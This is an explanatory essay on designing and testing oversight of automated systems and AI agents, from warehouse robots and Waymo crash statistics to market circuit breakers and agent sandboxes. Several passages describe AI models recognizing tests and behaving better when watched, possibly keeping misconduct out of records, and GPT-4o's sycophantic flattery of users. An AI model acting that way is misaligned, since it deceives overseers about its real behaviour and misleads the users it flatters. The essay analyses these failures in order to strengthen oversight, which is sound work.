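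Raters may also disagree because an item is ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates raters' errors from differences in how they interpret an item. Two raters who would each accept either of two answers may pick different ones if the form allows only one choice. Asking them to mark every acceptable answer would show that they agree. If raters still differ, the developer should check the instructions before collecting more ratings.

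### Systems that behave differently when inspected

More inspections will not correct the error if the system recognizes them. Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary runs but in only 0.1% of runs in which it suspects a test, and that it recognizes 90% of inspections. Inspectors will see violations in

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59% of runs.

The true rate in ordinary work is 5%, more than eight times the 0.59% that the inspectors measured. A thousand more inspections would make their estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

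A machine can behave differently during a test without any awareness. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

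AI models may recognize tests from clues in the task. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

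This makes good test results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If the cause is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work.

Companies can reduce the problem by recording every run and choosing afterwards which records to read, so that nothing during a run shows whether people will inspect it. A system that expects any record might be read has reason to behave well in every run, though it may also try to keep its misconduct out of the records.

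Scrutiny can temporarily affect overseers too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An employer who observes an overseer for one announced day a year may see more caution than usual.

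### Where discretion helps

A company could make its overseers consistent by giving them all the same rule, but if the rule is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. For example, if one person leaves refunds off a checklist for reviewing billing code, everyone who follows it would miss them too. Even a recommendation that people are free to ignore can influence many of them at once. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

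Discretion lets someone with better information depart from the rule, as the best bail judges did. One compromise is to let overseers stop any action they distrust but not approve an action the rule forbids. This works for a command to delete a database, because a mistaken refusal delays work by only a few hours. It would be wrong for sentencing, because it would have stopped Virginia's judges from being merciful. Requiring judges to give a written reason for each override would at least let others see whether they were correcting the rule or ignoring it.

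Unpredictability is also useful in scheduling inspections. Suppose a contractor saves $100 each time it skips the daily check of the warehouse robots' brakes, and pays $1,000 if an inspector finds that it skipped one. If the inspector comes every Monday, the contractor can do Monday's check, skip the other four and pay no penalty. If she instead decides at random each morning, with a one-in-five chance of inspecting, each skipped check carries an expected penalty of $200, which is more than the $100 it saves. An AI agent may not respond to penalties as a contractor does, but random inspections at least prevent it from learning the schedule.

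But her verdicts should stay predictable. If she overlooks half of the skipped checks she could have found, the expected penalty falls to $100, and the contractor no longer loses money on average by skipping checks.

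## Reading aggregated reports for rare hazards

A manager responsible for 1,000 warehouses cannot read every inspector's findings, so she gets a daily report with a few totals and averages. This is aggregated oversight, and it can fail even if every inspector does the job well, because the report may leave out the one finding that matters.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose that robots make 1,000 trips a day at each warehouse and that one trip in 1,000 fails. Then a faulty update raises the failure rate at one site to 5%. The average across all the sites becomes

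(999 × 0.1% + 1 × 5%) / 1,000 = 0.1049%

In the manager's report, the company-wide failure rate rises from 0.100% to 0.105%. At the site itself, failures have risen from about 1 a day to 50. The company's daily total has risen from about 1,000 to 1,049, but chance alone moves it by about 32 (one standard deviation), so the manager has no reason to look further. She would have been alarmed by midday if she had seen the site's own count.

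An average leaves out where the failures happened, and a daily total also leaves out when during the day they happened. Fifty failures spread over a day may have 50 small causes, but 50 within ten minutes probably have one large cause and will overwhelm the people who answer the alerts.

A report that counts every failure equally hides severity. If dropped boxes decrease from 40 to 20 a month while injured workers increase from zero to two, the total falls from 40 to 22, which looks like an improvement.

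An unusual event may not fit any of the report's categories. When Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touched its car. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin without touching anything, so a reader of those figures would not learn of it.

### A total that improves while every part gets worse

A change in the mix of work can make a total misleading. In this invented example, a company moves most of its robots' trips from crowded aisles to open floor.

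| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 50 failures in 50,000 trips (0.10%) | 108 in 90,000 (0.12%) |
| Crowded aisles | 500 failures in 50,000 trips (1.00%) | 120 in 10,000 (1.20%) |
| Total | 550 failures in 100,000 trips (0.55%) | 228 in 100,000 (0.23%) |

The total failure rate fell by more than half, although the robots became 20% less reliable in both places. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The fall is real, and fewer people may have been hurt. But a manager who credits the new software will not expect the failure rate to rise when the trips through crowded aisles resume.

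She can separate the two effects by applying April's rates to March's mix of trips. Half the trips at 0.12% and half at 1.20% give 0.66%, which is 20% higher than March's rate.

A milder version appears in real crash data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. Between 2022 and 2023, the human drivers' rate of injury crashes rose by 27% for all cities combined, but by only 9% in Phoenix and not at all in San Francisco. Most of the combined increase came from adding Los Angeles, which has a higher rate, to the comparison in 2023, when Waymo began driverless trips there.

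### How little a clean record proves

A report of "no incidents" is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

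Under the rule of three, if an agent has deleted files 1,000 times without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 100,000 deletions a day, that would be 300 mistakes a day. Showing that the agent makes fewer than one mistake per million deletions takes about three million deletions without a mistake.

The trials also have to resemble the agent's later work. Three million deletions of temporary files are weak evidence of how it handles a live database, and each new version of the agent needs its own record.

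The rule assumes that overseers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the company needs six million trials. Even a long clean record can therefore be weak evidence if the team notices few failures.

### From test miles to crash records

The same arithmetic ruled out test driving as a way to prove that driverless cars were safe. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated how far the cars would have to drive, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

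| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million |
| The death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| The death rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion |
| The injury rate is 20% lower | 161 million |
| The crash rate is 20% lower | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The figure in the second row is much larger because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of deaths, and an estimate within 20% requires about 96 deaths. The last three rows allow a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

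A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years for the first test and about 500 for the third. Google's fleet then had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies sold the cars to the public. They recommended adding simulations, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence comes in.

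Robotaxis have since covered much more of that distance. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure means about 3 such crashes, when human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

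Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the record is less informative about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the first test requires.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

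Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. Its overall crash rate was 68% lower, and the published rates imply that little of this gap came from differences in where Waymo and humans drove. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, but if human drivers' miles had been spread across the cities in the same way, the gap would have been 67%.

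The Austin figure comes from two crashes in roughly half a million miles. A count that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below human drivers' to nearly four times theirs. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Managers who break a total into subgroups will often see alarming figures like the early Austin one, and they need to know how many events each figure is based on.

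The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison. Teoh and colleagues put human drivers in the San Francisco area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but readers should know about them. Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either benchmark.

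Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no one on board to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Current data therefore firmly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in these cities. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars compare with a careful driver. It also leaves out freeways and does not cover other companies, which publish little or nothing about their mileage.

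### How often remote staff step in

Waymo's crash record reflects the combined performance of its cars and its remote staff. Outsiders would need to know how often staff intervene to judge how much the cars depend on people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven declined to give it. The office argues that cars needing frequent help are less autonomous than their makers suggest, and that companies making bold safety claims should disclose the figure to the public.

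Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash report database does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In the crashes they studied, it listed a remote operator or assistant for Cruise's driverless cars and nobody for Waymo's, although Waymo also uses remote assistance.

Waymo's staffing gives only a rough upper limit on how often its cars can get help. With all 3,000 cars on the road, its 70 or so agents could answer at most 1.4 requests per car per hour if each took a minute, or 8.4 if each took ten seconds. A published request rate, together with the time each request takes, would show how close a team is to its limit. The rate would also show whether the cars need less help as the software improves, and how quickly requests multiply in a storm or a blackout.

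The rate of requests for remote help would not show whether the cars are safe. A car may send few requests because it drives well or because it fails to recognize trouble. A company can halve its rate by improving the software or by removing a precaution that triggers requests. The rate also counts a question about a dirty seat the same as one about a school bus.

Companies could reasonably worry that a public ranking would push them to make their cars ask for help less often, even when the cars need it. Reporting requests by type would reduce that pressure, especially if companies also reported the share of answers that changed what the car did and the share that were wrong. Companies would also have to count the mistakes cars made without asking for help, which they can find only by checking recordings of ordinary driving.

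### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Aggregated figures can also mislead a company about its own product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score their answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

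Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also gave it to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behavior felt slightly off.

The numbers were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to release the update. By Sunday, April 27, early use had shown that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

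Part of this failure came from aggregation, which counts a thumbs-up from someone the model has helped the same as one from someone it has flattered. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Someone who really wanted such a reply might well have rated it highly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

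Rare harm also has little effect on an average. Suppose a new version pleases 60% of users instead of 55% but encourages one in 10,000 to do something dangerous. A trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, and the approval rate would still rise by five points. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would affect 50,000 people.

The decision to release the update was a different kind of failure. OpenAI received the testers' warning before the release, so it was not lost in averaging, but the company gave it less weight than the numbers. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Better statistics would have made the choice easier, but the company could have delayed the update without them.

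In OpenAI's defense, the warning was vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A company that canceled every update that felt slightly off would release very few updates. But OpenAI could have given the testers a few more days to find conversations that showed what was bothering them. It has since said it will test for sycophancy and will block a release over concerns about the model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

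### Harms that show only in totals

Some harms are invisible in single events, so reading more raw records would not reveal them. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of 1,000 men and 24% of 1,000 equally qualified women. Each rejection may look defensible on its own, but the six-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, the bias also became visible only when the researchers combined many people's choices.

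Slow drift is also easy to miss. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month and makes 100 mistakes, and its error rate grows by 2% a month. The next month, it makes about two more mistakes, far fewer than the normal variation of about ten. After two years, it makes about 161 a month. A manager who compares each month only with the one before may never notice, so the report should also compare each month with a fixed baseline.

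Totals also help readers judge how typical a dramatic event is. The deaths and injuries in the Uber and Cruise crashes led to the shutdown of both companies' programs. Teoh and colleagues note that such crashes may not be typical of driverless cars, and they needed millions of miles of data to establish what is typical.

Their work also shows that relying on raw events is laborious. They first had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and they say that reading the descriptions one by one is unsustainable as fleets grow.

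### A report that keeps rare events visible

The warehouse manager needs the totals and a short route from them to the events that matter. Her daily report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Total, with the number of trips | 1,049 failures in 1,000,000 trips; the starting rate predicts 1,000 |
| Subgroups | Site 417: 50 failures in 1,000 trips; normally 1 |
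| Worst cases | A robot pinned a worker's foot for 4 seconds at site 88 |
| Near misses | 14 emergency stops within a meter of a person; normally 6 |
| Gaps | No camera coverage at site 203 for 5 hours |
| Warnings from staff | "The robots at 417 brake late since the update." No reply yet |

The subgroup line needs a threshold, because with 1,000 sites some will have high failure counts by chance. If each site averages one failure a day, three or four sites will have five or more on a normal day, but fifty at one site is too many to be chance. The report should also group failures by software version and type of task, since a fault in one version may cause only a few failures at each site.

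An aggregated report should include the worst cases even when the total looks good, and someone has to rank them by the harm they did or could have done. A severe event deserves an explanation even if it happened only once.

Near misses give earlier evidence than injuries because there are more of them. If injuries double from two a month to four, that may easily be chance, but if near misses double from 200 to 400, something has changed. Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as injuries and people report them. If managers reward sites for low counts, people will report fewer near misses, even if just as many happen.

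A report should keep a staff warning in the person's own words and name someone who must answer it. If a comment about late braking were converted into a satisfaction score, the report would no longer mention the braking.

Finally, each number should link to the events behind it. Waymo does something similar for its crash data, with downloadable files that identify the federal report for every crash it counts. Such links are less useful when the reports are incomplete, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the federal crash descriptions and some descriptions entirely.

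Since June 2025, US rules have also exempted many minor collisions from federal reporting. This saves researchers a lot of reading, since 78% of the incidents in the study were too minor to count. But a company should keep its own records of minor collisions, because several scraped bumpers on one street may be the first sign of a fault that later injures someone.

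## Adding automatic safeguards where people are too slow

Even a report that lists every near miss comes too late to stop a robot that is about to hit someone. In the warehouse, a robot that turns toward a worker on foot reaches him in two seconds, but the operator needs at least 55 seconds to stop it. Better training or a better screen might cut her delay by ten seconds. When the delay is this much longer than the time to harm, the company has to limit what the machine can do without her.

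### Ways to close the gap

| Safeguard | Invented example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | Robots drive at half speed near people | Fewer deliveries |
| Make actions reversible | Deleted files stay recoverable for a week | Files are unavailable until someone restores them |
| Release changes in stages | New software runs at 10 of 1,000 sites first | Rare faults may not show up at 10 sites |
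| Limit size or rate | An agent can refund $200 at a time and $2,000 an hour | Large legitimate refunds have to wait |
| Restrict what the system can reach | The agent's password opens only a test database | The agent cannot do work on the live one |
| Stop automatically at a boundary | A robot brakes when its sensor detects something close ahead | Some stops are unnecessary |
| Do not deploy | People keep doing the work at the loading dock | The company loses the benefit |

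Suppose the robot moves at 2 meters per second and the worker is 4 meters away. Halving the robot's speed gives the operator four seconds instead of two, but she needs 55. The robot would have to move at 7 centimeters per second to give her enough time. Lowering the speed helps an automatic brake much more, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that slows by 2 meters per second every second needs 1 meter to stop from full speed, but only 25 centimeters from half speed.

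A rate limit caps the damage at the limit multiplied by the response delay. If an agent can refund $2,000 an hour and nobody stops a fault for three hours, it can give away at most $6,000. With the same delay, a company that can tolerate a loss of only $1,000 has to lower the limit to about $333 an hour. The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each refund, because an agent that can pay out only $200 at a time can still do so a thousand times. Automatic enforcement of Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have stopped its trading within seconds.

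Staged release helps only if each stage lasts long enough for people to find a fault. Ten sites together make 10,000 trips a day. By the rule of three, a day without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. There could still be close to 300 failures a day once all 1,000 sites have the software.

### Undoing what an agent has done

A company can save copies of an AI agent's working state and restore an earlier copy after the agent makes a mistake. This does not recall a payment the agent has already sent. The restored agent may also have no record of the payment and send it again.

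The same thing can happen when a confirmation gets lost. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiver can ignore repeats. In another test they cite, such keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The keys are less dependable with agents, because an agent may reword its request when it retries, and the receiver then treats it as a new one.

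Delaying an action is often easier than undoing it. An agent can put its emails and payments in an outbox, where software or a person checks them before they leave. If the outbox holds everything for an hour, an overseer has an hour to stop a wrong payment that would otherwise go out at once. Some messages lose their value if they wait, so the company needs to decide which ones can skip the outbox.

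### Safety envelopes

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argued that putting a person into every fast decision removes much of the reason for using machine learning, but that machine learning fails in ways that still call for a person. A safety envelope is meant to combine automatic limits with human judgment. The system can act freely within limits that a fast, simple check enforces, and people set and revise those limits at their own pace.

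His example of an envelope with a mathematical guarantee was responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than c.

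Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 meters per second squared. The car behind covers 10.25 meters before it starts to brake and 55.1 meters while braking, and the car in front needs 25 meters to stop. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. A computer can check this many times a second without any information about how the driving software makes its decisions. If every car follows the full set of rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times hold, the cars will never collide.

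Few systems are predictable enough for such a proof. Manheim's example of a cruder envelope was the circuit breaker in financial markets, which stops trading after a large price movement without modeling why prices move. He proposed a "dynamic" envelope, in between the two, whose limits change with the circumstances. Suppose software bans accounts that spread automated propaganda, and an attacker feeds it messages designed to make it ban innocent people. A second program could detect that the messages had changed and pause the bans or exclude the new data from training. People would then have time to work out whether the cause was an attack or a wider change in behavior.

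Manheim called this a stop-gap and knew of no existing system of the kind. Since then, the engineering association IEEE has published a standard (2022) on what safety models for automated driving should assume about other road users, and developers have begun to put fixed checks around AI agents. But most of the practical experience with pausing a fast system comes from stock markets.

### Circuit breakers in stock markets

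US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. Under the current rules, software compares the S&P 500 share index every second with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

The 7% market-wide circuit breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, including one second after the market opened on March 16. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, the stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities in time. CME, which runs the main market in stock index futures, relied on staff to stop trading by hand. They were already on a conference call with the other exchanges each time the breaker tripped, but still took about a minute, during which some 4,400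 contracts traded. People who know an event is coming and have only one thing to do are about as fast as overseers get, so planners can use a minute as a rough best case for manual intervention.

The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Its members run or trade on these markets, and much of their evidence was that prices became steadier after trading resumed, which might have happened anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts. It found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the study concluded that the halts helped to stabilize the market. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days.

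A much shorter pause can also work. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, futures on the S&P 500 fell 5% in four and a half minutes. Trading then paused automatically for five seconds, after which selling eased and buyers returned, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Five seconds is not long enough to investigate a crash, but CME Group (2010) explained that the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported.

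A circuit breaker can also act in steps. In South Korea, a fall of 5% in share index futures that lasts a minute suspends only program trading, for five minutes. Such a fall triggered a suspension on November 23, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Earlier that month, a fall of more than 8% had stopped all trading in the index's shares for 20 minutes. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

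People revise these limits over months. After March 2020, CME widened its overnight price limit from 5% to 7% to match the stock market's. It also had futures reopen five minutes before stocks to give traders a better idea of what stocks were worth.

### Wrong limits and hazards inside them

In the driving example, a gap of 40 meters is safe only if the car behind can brake at 4 meters per second squared. If worn brakes reduce this to 3, the safe gap is 59 meters. A car that kept a 40-meter gap would stay within its envelope but could still hit the car in front at about 24 miles per hour.

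A badly chosen limit can encourage what it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Once trading resumed after the first halt, investors had reason to sell before a further fall ended trading for the day. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

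Even a correctly set limit doesn't prevent harmful actions that fall within it. An agent that can refund up to $200 at a time may refund the wrong customers all day. Adding a limit for every such mistake would eventually stop the agent from doing its job, so people still need to review a sample of the actions that the limits allow.

A safeguard may also cover only part of the system. The five-second pause in the flash crash applied to futures but not to individual stocks. The official investigation found more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

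### When stopping is dangerous

A safeguard that stops a machine has to leave it somewhere it can safely stay. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it enters a stable state, such as being parked at the roadside, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle has to reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over.

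In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Before the San Francisco blackout, he wrote that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited for remote help. He thought they belonged in level 4 if they kept moving safely or reached a minimal risk condition, but arguably in level 3 if they would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not. He sees the cars that stopped in lanes and intersections during the blackout as an example of why the requirement is necessary.

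His argument matters beyond the choice of label. If a car needs a remote person's answer before it can leave a traffic lane, that person is part of its fallback, and the car is stuck if she is busy or the connection fails. A company cannot claim that once the car has stopped, her delay is harmless, because the car may be blocking an ambulance or another driver may run into it.

A rule that cars must always leave the lane would also be dangerous, because the right place to stop depends on what is around and under the car. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since a careful driver would stay put after hitting someone.

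The number of cars that stop at once also matters, because a fallback designed for one car at a time can fail when fifty cars use it on the same street. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost connections and overwhelmed remote assistants.

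Software can have a dangerous fallback as well. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of an AI system in which one agent directed several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter, itself a safeguard, had blocked the directing agent and ended its work. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. An error message would have been safer, because a user could not have mistaken it for a result.

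### Containing AI agents

Sandboxing means limiting how an agent can directly affect the world, for example by cutting off its internet access or letting it work only on copies of files. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that this makes agents much easier to oversee, but that it cannot always be used where an agent's job is to act on the outside world. A sandbox also has to be closed in practice. PocketOS's agent could reach the live database because the test version was not closed off.

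A permission limit would have helped in that case. If the key the agent found had worked only on test storage, the deletion would have failed.

Some developers put a gate between the agent and everything it can change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the AI model chooses from a fixed list of action types and fills in the details. The gate, an ordinary program with no AI in it, allows or refuses the action. The paper proves that if the gate works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a refused or unlisted action to be carried out. The proof does not cover allowed actions that turn out to be harmful.

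*AgentWall* (2026) describes a gate with a third option, asking the user about actions that are ambiguous or could have a large impact. These gates are close to the envelope Manheim had in mind, since people write the rules in advance and a program applies them at full speed.

Checks that block an agent's actions don't have to make it less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short programs checked an agent's proposed actions against the current state of a database. The agent completed more tasks with the checks than without them, because the checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data.

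Simple checks work best for rules that a program can test exactly, such as a spending limit. A rule against emailing confidential information requires a judgment about what is confidential, and a check that relies on an AI model for that judgment can be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such checks, lists fallible judgments among the ways agents depart from the classical theory of software monitors. Irreversible effects are another, because a monitor that detects a violation only after an email has gone out cannot take the email back.

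Developers can also release a model in stages, beginning with a small group of users, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot do this once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone may have downloaded them. Developers who plan to publish the weights therefore have to do the staged testing first.

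They recommend several independent layers of protection, since none is reliable alone. As with two watchers, a second layer adds little if it misses the same hazards as the first.

### Which controls reach errors in long tasks

Limits on actions do little when an agent has misunderstood its task. Wang and colleagues had an AI model judge, for each of their 95 failed runs, which controls could have both detected the original error and reached the part of the system it affected.

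| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal, limits and permissions at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings before it acts | 43% |
| A rule that ends stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 32% |
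| Saved copies of the agent's state | 1% |

Saved copies score so low partly because they help only after something else has detected the error. Even then, returning the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

The agents' own attempts at recovery failed for a similar reason. In 34 runs, agents retried, changed plans or responded in some other way, but none of these responses fully removed the error. When an agent changed its plan, it typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

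Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much repairing errors could help. Suppose each step of a task has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure. Without repairs, the agent avoids permanent failure for 100 steps only about 10% of the time. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, this rises to about 60%.

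The percentages in the table are an AI model's judgments, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, and none changed a shared or outside system. The study is therefore good evidence that blocking forbidden actions will not catch most reasoning errors, but it does not measure how well blocking prevents harm to live databases or bank accounts. Human review may also have scored low because the recorded runs involved no people.

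### What to leave to people

Liu and Xu would divide authority by risk. AI could decide routine matters alone, while people would supervise it when the risk is moderate and make the final decision when the risk is high. This works when people have time to decide. An emergency brake doesn't allow that time, so people have to decide beforehand when it should act.

Engineers can measure how quickly a robot stops, but setting such limits also requires somebody to decide how many unnecessary stops are acceptable to avoid one injury. A program that adjusted its own limits to keep deliveries on time might gradually remove the protection, so it should be able to tighten them by itself but need a person's approval to loosen them.

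People are also better at judging cases the designers did not foresee. The brake can stop a robot in front of an unfamiliar object without identifying it. This gives a person time to recognize that the object is, say, a stretcher and clear the whole aisle for the paramedics.

She should also decide whether the machine starts again. Markets can reopen on a timer because the pause gives buyers time to return, but a faulty machine is still faulty when the timer runs out. If Knight's router had paused for 15 minutes and then restarted by itself, it would have gone back to losing money.

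People can also misjudge a restart, as Knight's technologists misjudged their repair, so a restart should begin on a small scale. The warehouse operator could run one robot at half speed in an empty aisle before releasing the others.

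## Testing whether the oversight works

The warehouse company could give its operator better cameras, more colleagues and robots that brake by themselves, and still not know what share of hazards she stops. Real hazards are too rare for the company to measure this quickly, so it has to define effective oversight and then test for it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

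| Condition | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and the possible remedies | No camera covers the aisle |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist supervisor of university admissions overrides high rankings for people of color |

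Some failures in earlier sections fit this scheme. The tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations could recognize a bad answer, but for months they had no causal power over the assistant. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment could reject biased advice, but their pay gave them little reason to prevent discrimination.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. A company can use the four conditions to look for weaknesses, but not to find out whether its overseers catch 50% of hazards or 95%.

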